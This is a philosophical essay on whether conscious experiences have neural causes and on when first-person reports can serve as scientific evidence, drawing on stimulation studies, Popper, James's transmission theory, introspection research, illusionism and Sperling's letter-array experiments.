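Most brain-imaging studies establish correlations. Kurthen takes as a typical example an experiment that Ochsner and colleagues published in 2002. Participants looked at photographs, some of them disturbing, and either attended to their feelings or reinterpreted the picture to feel less upset. When they reinterpreted the disturbing pictures, parts of the prefrontal cortex became more active, while activity fell in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion.

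The experimenters varied the instructions but did not directly manipulate the brain. The data therefore don't rule out that the instruction to reinterpret produced the calmer feeling and the prefrontal activity separately, as a drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer reading and a storm. The scanner also measured changes in blood oxygen rather than the activity of neurons, and the researchers inferred people's experiences from the instructions and from interviews afterwards.

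In the same year, Olaf Blanke and colleagues reported an experiment that changed the brain directly. Before operating on a woman with epilepsy, they stimulated her right angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, through electrodes on its surface. At currents of 2 to 3 milliamperes, she felt that she was sinking into the bed or falling from a height. At 3.5 milliamperes, she saw herself lying in bed from above, and two further stimulations had the same effect.

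This is much better evidence of causation than a scan, even though it comes from one patient. The researchers controlled the timing and strength of the current, so a hidden common cause is an unlikely explanation. Increasing the current in the same place also changed what she experienced. The result does not show that activity in the angular gyrus is *necessary* for seeing oneself from above, since activity elsewhere might produce the same experience.

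Evidence from brain damage and anaesthetics supports the same conclusion. Damage to the visual cortex disturbs conscious vision, and damage to the language areas at the back of the brain impairs the understanding of speech. An anaesthetist can make a patient unresponsive with a drug and then let the patient wake up, a degree of control that strokes don't allow. Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses, because strokes rarely affect only a single brain region, anaesthetics act on the whole body, and an unresponsive patient may still be conscious.

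Kurthen denies that stimulation or lesions provide evidence that the brain causes experiences. In his view, the only uncontroversial causal relation in Blanke's experiment is between the electrical current and the altered brain state. He holds that the altered brain state and the woman's experience are again only correlated.

The strength of this objection depends on what we require of a cause. Kurthen distinguishes two kinds of theory. In the first, a cause passes something physical, such as energy, to its effect. In the second, it is enough that the effect follows from the cause by a law, or would not have occurred without it. Electrode experiments have not shown anything passing from the angular gyrus to an experience. But if a cause only has to make a difference to its effect, the experiment is ordinary causal evidence, like the evidence that a drug lowers blood pressure when nobody yet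 knows how it works. Kurthen ultimately allows us to call the relation causal as long as we do not mean a physical connection.

His objection is stronger against using stimulation to choose between causation, supervenience and identity. If the woman's experience *was* the altered activity in her brain, the current would still have changed it. Timing might help, since causes usually come before their effects and nothing comes before itself. But researchers would have to date the start of an experience as precisely as they can date the firing of a neuron. Kurthen doubts that this is possible, because a process such as reinterpreting a photograph does not start abruptly at a particular millisecond.

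### Identity and parallelism

Feigl, who defends the identity theory, admits that no conceivable evidence could decide between it and *parallelism*, the view that mental events and brain events are distinct but correspond one to one. He imagines an "autocerebroscope", a device that lets people watch a magnified picture of their own brain activity while they attend to what they feel. If a woman's anger grows and the activity on the screen grows with it, a parallelist will say that she has observed two matching processes, and an identity theorist will say that she has observed one process in two ways.

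Popper explains why in *Four Materialist or Physicalist Positions*, from the same 1977 book. The identity theory is a limiting case of parallelism, just as two lines that coincide are a limiting case of parallel lines, "parallel with the distance zero". It therefore entails parallelism, and any observation that refuted parallelism would refute it too. The identity theory is stronger, but its additional claim that "the distance is zero" adds no potential falsifier. For the same reason, evidence for the identity theory is always evidence for parallelism. Heidelberger, in *The Mind-Body Problem in the Origin of Logical Empiricism*, traces Feigl's identity theory back through his teacher Moritz Schlick to a form of nineteenth-century parallelism.

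Popper attacks the one-to-one correspondence that the two theories share. If the second look at the flower is a new experience rather than a repetition of the first, consciousness may not be made up of recurring elements, and it is then unclear what corresponds to what. He therefore regards the correspondence as baseless, "though certainly not as empirically refuted".

Smart separates two disputes. The first, over whether sensations are processes in the brain or in the heart or liver, is empirical, and the evidence overwhelmingly favours the brain. The second is between materialism and *epiphenomenalism*, the view that brain processes cause experiences that are distinct from those processes and have no effects. No conceivable experiment could decide between these two views. Smart compares the epiphenomenalist to the naturalist Philip Gosse, who held that God created the earth about 4000 BC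 complete with fossils and eroded cliffs. No evidence can count against Gosse's theory, but it requires us to accept millions of facts without explanation, such as the exact shape of a pterodactyl's bones.

Smart therefore appeals to simplicity. If experiences were something over and above brain processes, basic laws of nature would have to connect them with arrangements of billions of neurons, but the basic laws we know of concern simple things such as particles. According to Closer To Truth's *Smart's Topic-Neutral Identity*, his fellow identity theorist U. T. Place regarded materialism as an empirical hypothesis rather than a consequence of simplicity. Place seems to be right about the brain and the liver, but it is difficult to see what observation he could have used against a parallelist.

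This matters for the neural-cause claim because a strict parallelist denies that brain events cause experiences. If causing an experience means producing it, the claim is false on strict parallelism and may well be true on the identity theory, and no observation could show which theory is right. On the interventionist reading, the claim passes the same tests whichever theory is true, because the patient's experience changes when a surgeon stimulates the angular gyrus, even in a parallelist's world.

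### James and the coloured glass

In his lecture *Human Immortality*, published in 1898, the psychologist and philosopher William James accepted that thought is a function of the brain and asked what kind of function it is. A kettle produces steam, which stops when the kettle is gone. But the trigger of a crossbow only releases the string, and coloured glass only transmits light from elsewhere. James suggested that the brain may work like the glass, with consciousness already existing "behind the scenes" and each brain letting through a limited and distorted part of it.

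A transmission theorist can explain the medical evidence that James mentions. Blows to the head abolish consciousness, drugs change the quality of our ideas, and seeing and hearing depend on particular regions of the brain. Changes to a brain that transmits consciousness could have these effects, just as cracking or tinting a window changes the light in a room. James argues that science can record only that consciousness varies as the brain does, and that both production and transmission are metaphysical additions to that fact. He replies to the objection that nobody can explain how a brain would transmit consciousness by saying that nobody can explain how it would produce consciousness either.

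We could tell transmission from production if we could examine consciousness before it reaches the brain. In each of James's comparisons, somebody can examine what is transmitted before it reaches the thing that transmits it. We can take away a pane of glass or look at the light on the other side, and an organist can check that there is air in the wind-chest before anyone touches a key. Nobody has found a way to do this with consciousness, and James does not say what might block it on its way to the brain or how a second receiver could pick it up.

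An experience that occurred while the brain was stopped would be evidence against production, but the absence of such experiences would not be evidence against transmission. James expects a person's stream of consciousness to vanish "entirely from this natural world" when the brain stops and, if it continues, to do so where we cannot observe it. He also does not commit himself to a view of what continues. When critics objected that only an impersonal consciousness could survive on his theory, he answered in the second edition that we may conceive of the world behind the veil "in as individualistic a form as one pleases".

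James thought some phenomena favoured transmission, such as mediums who know things about their sitters that they could not have learned through the senses. Such cases, if genuine, would refute the assumption that all brain activity starts with the sense organs, but James himself describes that assumption as a separate notion that has become "knit up" with the production theory. A brain that received information by some unknown route might still produce the experience of having it.

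A critic can therefore reply that a transmission theory which matches every lesion result predicts nothing of its own. If a stroke in one region takes away speech and a stroke in another takes away the ability to recognize objects, the transmission theorist says that each region lets through the ability that was lost. The theorist could have explained the reverse results just as well. Gosse's account of fossils likewise fits any fossils that might be found.

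The claim that the brain produces consciousness does not, on its own, predict which stroke will take away speech either. Such predictions come from detailed hypotheses about what each brain region does, and a transmission theorist can use all of them. The transmission theorist also posits a reservoir of consciousness, which plays no part in the predictions. James considered this an advantage because consciousness would not have to arise anew in each brain, but it is an advantage only if we have some other reason to believe in the reservoir.

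The theory is also more compatible with the neural-cause claim than it first appears. A pane of red glass changes the light in a room, which makes it a cause on the interventionist reading. If James is right, every experience in ordinary life can have a neural cause in this sense. The consciousness behind the veil, which needs no brain, would be an exception that makes the claim false, but nobody could observe it.

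### Popper, Eccles and Sperry

Both of Popper's pieces come from *The Self and Its Brain*, in which he and Eccles defended *interactionism*, the view that mind and brain are distinct and act on each other. In Popper's terms, World 1 is the physical world, World 2 is the world of experiences, and World 3 is the world of theories and other products of the mind. He thinks all materialists hold that World 1 is closed, meaning that physical processes can and must be explained entirely in physical terms, but he rejects this principle.

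One of Popper's examples is the logician Gottlob Frege. Frege's book on the foundations of arithmetic was partly printed when a letter from Bertrand Russell led him to see that it contained a contradiction. The contradiction had gone unnoticed for years, so Popper argues that it was not a state of anybody's brain. Once Frege understood it, he wrote that arithmetic was tottering, and writing is a physical event. Popper concludes that a logical fact acted on the physical world through Frege's mind. A materialist can answer that Frege's brain processed the letter and moved his hand. Popper's argument against this is philosophical, and he does not point to any hand movement that physiology fails to explain.

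According to Feigl, an interactionist should expect such a failure. If a boy pushes a rolling billiard ball or lifts it off the table, the laws of mechanics and the earlier positions of the balls no longer suffice to predict their paths. If minds act on brains in the same way, physical laws should fail to predict some neural events, and someone using an autocerebroscope should find acts of will that do not match particular states of the cortex. The philosopher Arthur Pap denied that interactionism and parallelism differ in any testable way. Feigl thinks they do, although he admits that the test is beyond present methods and bets that it would go against interactionism.

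Interactionism does not by itself contradict the neural-cause claim. Broad's list includes both the dependence of mind on brain and a principle that allows mental events to change the brain directly. A decision could have both a neural cause and neural effects. The two views conflict only if some mental events, or some of their features, start in the mind.

Eccles hypothesised that the unity of conscious experience is provided by the mind "and not by the neural machinery". When we see and smell a red flower, we have one experience of a flower, although the brain processes colour and scent in different places. If the mind supplies this unity, then one feature of almost every experience has no neural cause.

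The neuroscientist Roger Sperry objected to this use of the evidence. In *Mind-Brain Interaction*, Sperry (1980) agrees with Eccles that experiences influence what neurons do, and that the unity of experience does not copy any unity in the brain's physiology. He had already made the second point in 1952. But he explains both without a separate mind. He thinks conscious experience is a property of brain activity as a whole and controls the firing of individual neurons, much as a wheel rolling downhill determines where its atoms go, although it consists of nothing but atoms. On this view, the lack of a matching unity among the neurons is no evidence for dualism, because we should expect it whether or not there is a separate mind.

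Sperry also insists that mental forces do not interrupt or violate the laws of physiology, and he reads Popper and Eccles as saying mostly the same thing. If he is right about them, interactionism loses the one falsifiable prediction Feigl found in it. But Popper's denial that World 1 is closed suggests he meant something stronger. Sperry's own theory is no easier to test, since he concedes that ideas in this area "are still beyond any direct experimental verification".

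Sperry distinguishes dualists from monists by whether they think conscious experience can exist apart from a functioning brain. He says it cannot, while Eccles believed that the conscious self survives the brain's death. An experience in someone whose brain had stopped working would be evidence for Eccles's view. It would also contradict the claim that experience has a neural cause, if that means neural activity is necessary for experience. However, investigators would have to rely on the person's later report to accept such a case.

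## When a first-person report can count as evidence

When a patient wakes from deep anaesthesia and describes a vivid experience, investigators have to infer that the experience took place before they can use the report against the neural-cause claim. This is difficult if, as Popper requires, other people must be able to test a basic statement, because they can hear the report but could not have observed the experience.

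### Conviction as a hypothesis

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper argues that a feeling of conviction, however strong, cannot justify a scientific statement. Even if he is so sure of what he saw that every doubt seems absurd, his certainty gives science no reason to accept the statement. An experience can lead an observer to accept a basic statement, but in Popper's view it justifies the statement no better than thumping the table would.

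Popper was arguing with Rudolf Carnap and Otto Neurath, two logical positivists who wanted to test science against *protocol sentences*, or records of immediate experience. Carnap at first thought that these records needed no confirmation. Neurath thought that scientists could delete a record that conflicted with a theory, but Popper objected that Neurath gave no rules for doing this, and that without rules anyone could rescue any theory. Popper gives reports of experience no special standing. "I see that this table here is white" is a claim about a person, and other people cannot test it any more easily than "this table here is white", though it may sound safer.

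But he does allow science to study convictions, and he treats "K. R. P. is convinced of this" as a psychological hypothesis. A psychologist can combine it with other theories to predict how K. R. P. will behave, and experiments can refute those predictions. We can treat a pain in the same way. If a woman has a sharp pain in a tooth, she should flinch when the dentist taps it and chew on the other side until a local anaesthetic takes effect, and observation could refute either prediction.

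In 1934, Popper thought that psychologists could not yet test hypotheses about what a person experienced to a high standard, and he advised investigators to rely on statements that are easier to check. "She said at 10:15 that she had felt a sharp pain" is easy to check if somebody recorded her, while "She felt a sharp pain" is a hypothesis that would explain why she said it. That this person had an experience at this time is one of the two premises needed to refute the neural-cause claim. It is also a hypothesis, so it has to be tested before it can be used in the refutation.

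### From the words to the pain

In everyday life, we believe some of what people tell us about themselves, reject some of it and correct the rest. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, in *Data from introspective reports* (2003), suggests that scientists do the same thing more explicitly and carefully. Suppose the woman is now in a laboratory and says, "I felt a sharp pain just then." The investigators might reason as follows:

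1. She said these words at 10:15.
2. She believed that she had just felt what she calls a sharp pain.
3. She believed that she had just felt what we call a sharp pain.
4. She had in fact felt one shortly before she spoke.
5. An experience of pain occurred in her at time t.

Each step after the first needs an auxiliary hypothesis. The investigators assume that she is sincere, that she uses words as they do, that she remembers correctly, and that they have dated the experience correctly.

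People have many reasons to give an answer they do not believe. Michel, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, describes a typical experiment with about two thousand trials. In each trial, a shape flashes on a screen, and the participant says whether it was a square or a diamond, then whether she saw it or guessed. A bored participant may press any button to move on, or answer "seen" because she has just answered "unseen" five times in a row. She may also give the answer she thinks the experimenter wants. Investigators can guard against this by paying the same for every answer, not telling her what they hope to find, and including trials in which they show nothing. In *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, McKilliam notes that random slips cancel out over many trials, because a slip of the finger is as likely to turn "no" into "yes" as the reverse. But someone who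 wants to please the experimenter makes the same error every time, so more trials do not help.

The same is true of vocabulary. As McKilliam puts it, one person's "brief glimpse" may be another's "no experience", and neither will notice the difference. To check the woman's use of "sharp", investigators can apply stimuli of known strength and see which ones she calls sharp, then ask again in different words. This does not show that her pain feels the way theirs does, but a somewhat different quality may not matter, because they need to know only that she felt a pain.

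A memory is easier to check when it is recent. *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies* (Piccinini, 2010) describes and defends descriptive experience sampling, a method developed by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt. A participant carries a beeper that goes off at random during the day. At each beep, she writes down what she was experiencing just before it, and the next day an investigator interviews her about her notes. Hurlburt asks about a single brief moment, keeps the delay short, and tells participants not to guess at the causes of what they felt. If the interview and the notes don't match, the investigator at least knows there is a problem.

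The beep also helps with dating, because it fixes the moment in question. In Neurath's example of a complete protocol sentence, there was a table in the room at 3:15, Otto put the observation into words in his head at 3:16, and the protocol dates from 3:17. A report of pain also involves at least three times, and the investigators want the earliest. They can measure how long the woman usually takes to press a button after a pinprick and subtract this delay, but this gives the time the pin touched her and only approximately the time the pain began. An error of half a second hardly matters for toothache, but it would matter a great deal if her brain had been inactive for only a few seconds. Errors in dating near-death experiences may be much larger.

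### What people get wrong about their experiences

Even a sincere person with a good memory may have been wrong about an experience while having it. Some philosophers think one kind of judgement is immune to this error. David Papineau's example, which McKilliam quotes, is the judgement that an experience is "like this", where "this" refers directly to the experience. McKilliam replies that, whether or not this is right, people can make errors as soon as they classify their experiences and describe them to someone else.

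The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has collected cases in which people seem to have been wrong about their own experience. In 1942, about seven in ten American students who answered a questionnaire said that they rarely or never saw colours in their dreams. When Schwitzgebel repeated the questionnaire about sixty years later, far fewer said so. He thinks it more likely that many people in at least one of the groups were wrong about their dreams than that dreams had changed. Familiarity with black-and-white films may have misled them. Schwitzgebel also asks people how much of what they see at any moment is clear. Many say most of it, and are then surprised that, while looking straight ahead, they cannot identify a playing card until it is almost in front of them.

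Schwitzgebel grants that people can hardly be mistaken about the most obvious features of what they see. Other experiences are much harder to describe accurately. McKilliam gives the example of being completely absorbed in a task, a feeling that ends as soon as we stop to examine it. Experiences produced by stimulating the brain may change from moment to moment, and the people who have them are often unsure how to describe them. Blanke's patient, who saw herself from above during stimulation, had an experience of this kind.

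According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, experimenters concluded that people usually have no introspective access to the processes behind their judgements and make up plausible but inaccurate explanations afterwards. A patient may therefore know by introspection that she had a vision but not what caused it, so her conviction that it came from outside the brain is very weak evidence.

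Most of these errors are about what an experience was like or why it occurred. A counterexample to the neural-cause claim requires only that some experience occurred at the right time. People are less likely to be wrong about whether they are having an experience while it is happening, but they may be wrong about it afterwards. A patient could wake with an apparent memory of an experience that never took place, if her brain formed the memory as she woke.

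*Could Introspection Be Unreliable* points out that some critics of introspection hold two incompatible views: that nobody can test claims about private experience, and that psychologists have shown many of these claims to be false. If Schwitzgebel's cases are real errors, investigators can sometimes check a report against other evidence.

### Whether anyone can validate a report

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 1997 that consciousness researchers break a rule scientists claim to follow, which is that different investigators must be able to apply a method and agree on the results. Researchers rely on their subjects' introspection, which nobody else can carry out, and Goldman would rather give up the rule than the research. He also rejects the weaker requirement that somebody must publicly validate a method before we trust it. We would need another way of knowing what people experience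 to check whether they report it accurately, and he thinks every available way depends on introspection. He suggests that researchers believe other people's reports because they tacitly trust their own introspection.

Piccinini calls a method public if different investigators can use it to answer the same questions and get the same data when they do. He thinks accepting private methods would let in pseudoscience. His example is a supposed method for seeing auras, in which you stand someone against a white background, stare at their forehead for at least thirty seconds, and look for a coloured halo out of the corner of your eye. Some people say they see one, but most who try would not. If private methods were legitimate, we could rely on the few who say they do.

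By this definition, he argues, the study of reports is public. The scientist is the observer, and the person who gives the report is more like a thermometer. In a discussion under the blog post *The unreliability of introspection*, he adds that the scientist starts gathering data only after the subject has produced the report. Two investigators can listen to the same woman describe her pain and write down the same words. It does not matter that nobody can repeat her pain. A lone astronomer may also see something that will never happen again, but other skilled observers would have seen it if they had been looking.

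Schwitzgebel said that the dispute makes no difference to how anyone does research. Piccinini disagrees, and his best example is a subject who contradicts herself. He says that on Goldman's view, contradiction is an investigator's only ground for rejecting a report. But Hurlburt finds that people contradict themselves very often. When a subject does so, Piccinini recommends asking further questions, looking for independent evidence and collecting more samples, since one of the two statements is probably closer to the truth. He also recommends having two people who do not know the hypothesis classify the reports separately.

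Even unusual reports can sometimes be checked in this way, as Hurlburt's work with a woman called Fran shows. Her reports suggested that she could have up to ten visual images at once, some lasting for hours or days, and that nothing she saw or imagined stood out as a figure against a background. Hurlburt predicted that ambiguous pictures, such as the one most people see alternately as a vase and as two faces, would not alternate for her, and he was right. Fran also used to watch three television sets at once, and could count money while following several conversations.

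This is good evidence that Fran's reports were not arbitrary, but it is less independent of them than it looks. The ambiguous-picture result presumably came from another report, because only Fran could say whether the pictures alternated. Her television habits do not depend on her reports, but they show only that she could follow several things at once, which she might have done without several streams of experience. Piccinini has shown that investigators can publicly check a report against other facts, but Goldman could still reply that they rely on introspection elsewhere to link those facts to experience.

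Michel thinks investigators can break this circle with two imperfect methods that correct each other. One uses what people say about their experiences. The other measures how well they distinguish stimuli, usually with a quantity called d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the proportion of squares that the participant calls squares, and F is the proportion of diamonds that she calls squares. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. If H is 84 per cent and F is 16 per cent, d′ is about 2. If she guesses blindly, H and F are equal and d′ is 0. People who can distinguish stimuli well are more likely to be conscious of them, so d′ is some evidence about experience. But if she does better than chance when she says she guessed, investigators often infer that she perceived the shapes unconsciously.

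Scientists built the first thermometers to agree with how hot or cold things felt, and later trusted them over those feelings. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. We rightly trust the thermometer instead. McKilliam accepts Michel's conclusion but doubts that this example supports it. The two sensations are discredited even without a thermometer, because they conflict and a bucket of water has roughly one temperature. By contrast, people with *blindsight*, who have damage to the visual cortex and can locate or identify objects that they deny seeing, are consistent in their denials.

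McKilliam's own solution is to start with reports that there is little reason to doubt, find out what else goes with them, and choose the explanation that best fits the whole pattern. For example, some people report seeing something when they imagine their house, and others report no visual experience. If the two groups also differ in many other ways, they probably have different experiences. If they are alike in every other way that normally goes with imagery, one group is probably mistaken. *Mental measurement and the introspective privilege* defends a similar view, that behavioural and physiological evidence together can outweigh what someone says.

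But methods that are reliable on average may not help with a single case. Michel explains that any one answer may be a fluke, so researchers usually analyse patterns over a whole task instead of trying to establish whether a participant consciously saw a particular stimulus. Averages fit Popper's requirement that a falsifying hypothesis describe a repeatable effect, but they are much less useful if the only evidence is one patient's single report of an experience under anaesthesia.

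### Words, beliefs or experiences

Daniel Dennett's *heterophenomenology* takes as its data what people say and believe about their experiences, without assuming that they are right, much as an anthropologist can record what a tribe believes about a forest god without deciding whether the god exists. People who disagree about consciousness can all accept these data. But "she believes that she was in pain while her brain was silent" does not contradict the neural-cause claim, because she may be wrong. Investigators have to decide whether she is. *How to Improve on Heterophenomenology* (Piccinini, 2010) proposes giving up Dennett's neutrality about whether reports are true.

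David Chalmers holds that experiences themselves are data, and that a report only gives outsiders an indirect way of learning about them. On his view, a theory that explained every word the woman says about her pain would still not explain the pain. Goldman also counts the private event as evidence, in a passage that Piccinini quotes in the comments on *First-person Data vs. Sense Data*. Piccinini replies that data, in the ordinary sense, are information that scientists collect. The dispute is partly about the word "data", because Chalmers can accept that investigators have only reports and recordings to work with and still insist that a theory of consciousness must explain more than these.

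Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) argue in *When philosophical nuance matters* that researchers should use first-person evidence alongside behaviour and brain measurements, because a science of consciousness could not begin without it. That seems right historically, since nobody would have looked for the brain activity that goes with pain if nobody had known from their own experience that pain exists.

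Love (2026) argues in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* that no way of collecting data will help. Science describes the world from no particular point of view, so any observer could reproduce its findings, while an experience exists from one person's point of view. Love concludes that a science of phenomenal consciousness is as misguided as a science of the meaning of life. Scientists can survey what people think the meaning of life is and find out which brain activity goes with reports of pain, but neither kind of finding settles the underlying question. He points out that no biological marker can prove or disprove that another person is in pain, and that researchers still treat patients' reports as the gold standard.

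Love is right that no measurement gives us someone else's point of view, but measurements and reports could still be evidence of what that person feels, since scientists regularly infer things they cannot observe. Love himself thinks we can reliably judge who is conscious by analogy and from behaviour, and denies only that we do so scientifically. Someone who accepts such judgments could presumably use them against the claim that every experience has a neural cause, whatever we call the method. If Love's denial is correct, though, it affects defenders of the claim as much as critics, because scientists could neither establish the claim nor find an experience without a neural cause.

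### Refuting a theory for oneself

Illusionism is the view that nobody has phenomenal (subjective) experience and that we only seem to have it. This is a universal claim, so a single experience would refute it. Anyone with a toothache can apparently supply the counterexample by saying "I am in pain now," so a person in pain seems better placed than a scientist to refute illusionism.

An illusionist such as the philosopher Keith Frankish can agree that you are in pain, if "pain" means a state that tissue damage typically causes and that makes you groan and want it to stop. He denies that this state also has a private, felt quality. In his view, you are sure it does because your brain represents it that way. "I am in pain now" contradicts illusionism only if "pain" already means something with a felt quality, which is what the illusionist disputes.

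Most people find illusionism very hard to accept. Love asks what would count as a real phenomenon in need of explanation if the painfulness of pain does not. In *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, DeBrota and List (2026) ask whether there can be an illusion without a conscious subject who has it. When a straight stick looks bent in water, somebody still experiences it as bent. Illusionists have to say that "seeming" requires no experience, only a representation or a tendency to judge that things are a certain way.

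Papineau's "like this" judgement may be infallible, but it doesn't settle the matter because it has so little content that an illusionist can accept it. "This has a felt quality that no physical description captures" does contradict illusionism, but it classifies the experience, and people can make mistakes when they classify. A critic will answer that "this hurts" lies somewhere between the two and is as certain as anything could be. The two sides disagree about whether "this hurts" already implies phenomenal experience.

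Suppose the critic is right and the woman with toothache has refuted illusionism for herself. Popper's rule need not stop her from rejecting the theory, since the rule is about what science may accept. But she cannot use her pain to refute the theory for anyone else. DeBrota and List distinguish "I am seeing a beige computer screen", which holds only from the speaker's point of view, from "Christian is seeing a beige computer screen at this time", which is true for everybody. "This woman is in pain", if true, is also true for everybody and would refute illusionism, but the rest of us have only her word and her behaviour. Illusionists expect her to say what she says, so her report does not count against their theory.

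People cannot refute the claim that every subjective experience has a neural cause by consulting their own experience, even to their own satisfaction. Someone in pain cannot feel that nothing in her brain caused it. If illusionism is true, there are no subjective experiences, so the claim is trivially true, just as "all swans are white" would be if there were no swans.

### Wiring two brains together

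If the difficulty is that only one person can observe a pain, a natural response is to find a way for someone else to observe it. In 1997 the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein imagined a cable of nerve fibres running from the colour-processing areas of one person's brain to those of another's, so that the second person would not have to rely on the first one's words. Schwitzgebel's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on introspection mentions such cases as possible ways to introspect someone else's mind, but calls their interpretation disputable. Another version of the entry, on his university website, also calls the cases marginal at best, given current scientific knowledge.

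Suppose a cable joins the woman's brain to that of a colleague in another room, and whenever she reports a sharp pain on her left side, he reports one too. This would be strong evidence that she is sincere and has reported the timing of her pains correctly, because he could not hear her or see her face. If he felt a dull ache whenever she reported a sharp pain, the investigators would have reason to recheck the cable or how she uses the word "sharp".

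But the pain he feels is his own. To conclude that hers is like it, the investigators have to assume that similar activity produces similar experiences in both brains, which is part of what they wanted to find out. Suppose the woman looks at a tomato and her colleague sees red. He may see red because the signals have reached the part of his brain that produces that experience, in which case he would see red even if she had the experience he calls green. A more complete connection might not help, because if the two shared one pain, there might be only one subject left and no second person to check anything. The result wouldn't persuade an illusionist either, since two brains can misrepresent themselves in the same way.

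A cable would be least useful in the case that matters most for the neural-cause claim, where the woman has an experience while her brain is silent. Nerve fibres carry neural activity, so nothing would pass along the cable, and her colleague would feel nothing, just as he would if she had had no experience. If interactionists are right, her experience might then set off activity in her brain, which the cable could carry to him. But a defender of the neural-cause claim would say that this activity had caused her experience, and her colleague could not tell from his own pain which came first.

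## Experiences that no report reveals

A patient known as G.K. is a harder case than the woman at one end of the cable, who could say that she was in pain. Since a brain injury, he can identify a single object on either side of him, but when there is one on each side, he identifies only the one on the right and says he does not see the other. Brain scans showed that when G.K. denied seeing a face on his left, his fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, was almost as active as when he reported seeing one. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), Ned Block points out that G.K. may have experienced the face without knowing it, or that activity in this region may not be enough for an experience; G.K. would deny seeing a face in either case.

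If people have experiences they can never report, the neural-cause claim could have counterexamples that no test would find. Someone might have an experience while her brain was inactive and be unable to report it or even notice it. A theory could also posit experiences that no test could exclude.

### Two claims about access

G.K. lacks what philosophers call *access* to the face. In *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, Phillips (2018) defines a person as having access to a content if it is directly available for a wide range of cognitive tasks, such as reporting it, reasoning about it or acting on it. "Directly" means without further processing, so the guesses of people with blindsight do not count as access.

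Access does not require the ability to report. A completely paralysed person cannot report anything, but she may still attend to a voice and remember what she heard. Block describes a patient who met the criteria for a vegetative state and was asked to imagine playing tennis. Her premotor cortex became active, as it does in healthy people, which suggests that she understood the request and was carrying it out.

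Two claims about access contradict each other:

- There is no experience without access: ∀x(Ex → Ax).
- Some experience occurs without access: ∃x(Ex ∧ ¬Ax).

Ex again means that x is an experience, and Ax means that its subject has access to it. One experience without access would refute the universal claim that subjects have access to all their experiences, and verify the existential claim that they lack access to at least one. The universal claim has the same form as "all swans are white", so its defenders cannot postulate an undiscovered cause, as defenders of the neural-cause claim can.

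It is difficult to show that someone is having an experience without also showing that they have access to it. Investigators learn about experiences from what people say or deliberately do, which is equally good evidence of access. No report could therefore be a counterexample to the claim that all experiences involve access. If a woman says that she is having an experience to which she has no access, her saying so shows that she has access to it. Reported experiences are also very weak support for the claim, because they would all involve access whether or not it was true. Surveying only white swans would be similarly weak support for the claim that all swans are white.

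The existential claim is just as hard to settle, since a failed search cannot refute it and a report cannot verify it. Block notes that we can draw conclusions about water too far away for anyone to observe because we are sure that our access to water is not part of what water is, but we are not sure that the same is true of experience.

### Twelve letters and a tone

In 1960, the psychologist George Sperling published an experiment that seemed to offer a way around this problem. Participants saw an array of letters, such as three rows of four, for 50 milliseconds. They said they had seen all or almost all of the letters but could name only about four.

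Sperling then added a tone just after the letters had disappeared. A high tone meant that participants should report the top row, a medium tone the middle row and a low tone the bottom row. They could name three or four letters from whichever row the tone indicated. As *The Representation of Orientation Semantics in Visual Sensory Memory* explains, participants cannot predict the row, so researchers assume that they would have done equally well on the others and multiply the score by the number of rows. Block, in *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011), puts the average at about 3.5 letters per row:

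3.5 letters × 3 rows = 10.5 letters out of 12

When the tone came half a second after the letters disappeared, the average fell to about 1.5 per row, or 4.5 in total, which is close to what people could name without a tone. Participants therefore seem to store almost the whole array but lose most of it before they can report it. However, *The Representation of Orientation Semantics in Visual Sensory Memory* did not find this effect in any of its three experiments, and several earlier studies had not found it either.

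A group at the University of Amsterdam found a longer-lasting memory store. Participants looked at eight rectangles for half a second. After a blank interval, they saw a second display and had to say whether one of the rectangles had changed orientation. If they weren't told which rectangle to judge until the second display appeared, they could keep track of about four. If a line pointed to its position during the blank interval, they could keep track of six or seven, even 1.5 seconds after the rectangles had disappeared. In a later version of the experiment, this advantage lasted up to four seconds.

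Block's argument from these results has four steps:

1. Participants say that they see all or almost all of the items.
2. The cues show that they have stored enough information to identify most of them.
3. Working memory, which holds what people can report and compare, has room for only about four.
4. The best explanation is that people experience more items than they have access to.

Block calls this *overflow*. He does not conclude that any letter was inaccessible, since the tone could have picked out any row. He compares the case to a lottery, in which most tickets must lose although any of them could win. The letters are at most examples of experiences that nobody accessed, which does not show that there are experiences nobody could access.

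Whether the letters in Sperling's experiment are a counterexample to the universal claim depends on how directly available a content has to be to count as accessible. According to the global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), a content becomes conscious when it is broadcast widely across the brain. Block calls a content accessible in the narrow sense if it is already in this workspace, and in the broad sense if it is already there or attention could bring it in. *Visual memory*, a 2026 review, says that Sperling's participants initially had access to all the information in the array. That is true in the broad sense, so the letters are not a counterexample if the claim is about broad access, but Block's argument is about narrow access.

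### Seeing letters without seeing which

Block's critics generally accept that participants stored most of the letters, but deny that they experienced them all. On one view, participants experienced the presence of letters but not the shape of each one. On another, they experienced scattered fragments. On both views, the rest of the information was unconscious until the tone directed attention to a row. The critics say participants think they saw every letter because they find one wherever they look, just as someone might think the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever they open the door.

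We sometimes overestimate how much we see. If a computer replaces every word on a page with Xs, except the few a reader is looking at, the reader does not notice. In an experiment by Sid Kouider and colleagues, some arrays contained a rotated or flipped letter, and participants sometimes reported seeing a normal one.

Block replies that Kouider's display was faint and was followed by a pattern that made the letters harder to see, so people recalled only about 1.5 letters per row. Even then, the illusion produced errors in only 10 to 15 per cent of cases. He also finds it hard to understand what it would be like to see a letter with no particular shape.

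He also objects that nobody has independent evidence of such a detailed unconscious memory. In one experiment, people who said they had not seen a striped patch could still compare its tilt with a later patch's, but they were right only slightly more than 55 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. This is fairly weak evidence against the critics, because the experimenters had deliberately made the first patch hard to see. An unconscious memory of clearly visible letters might be much better.

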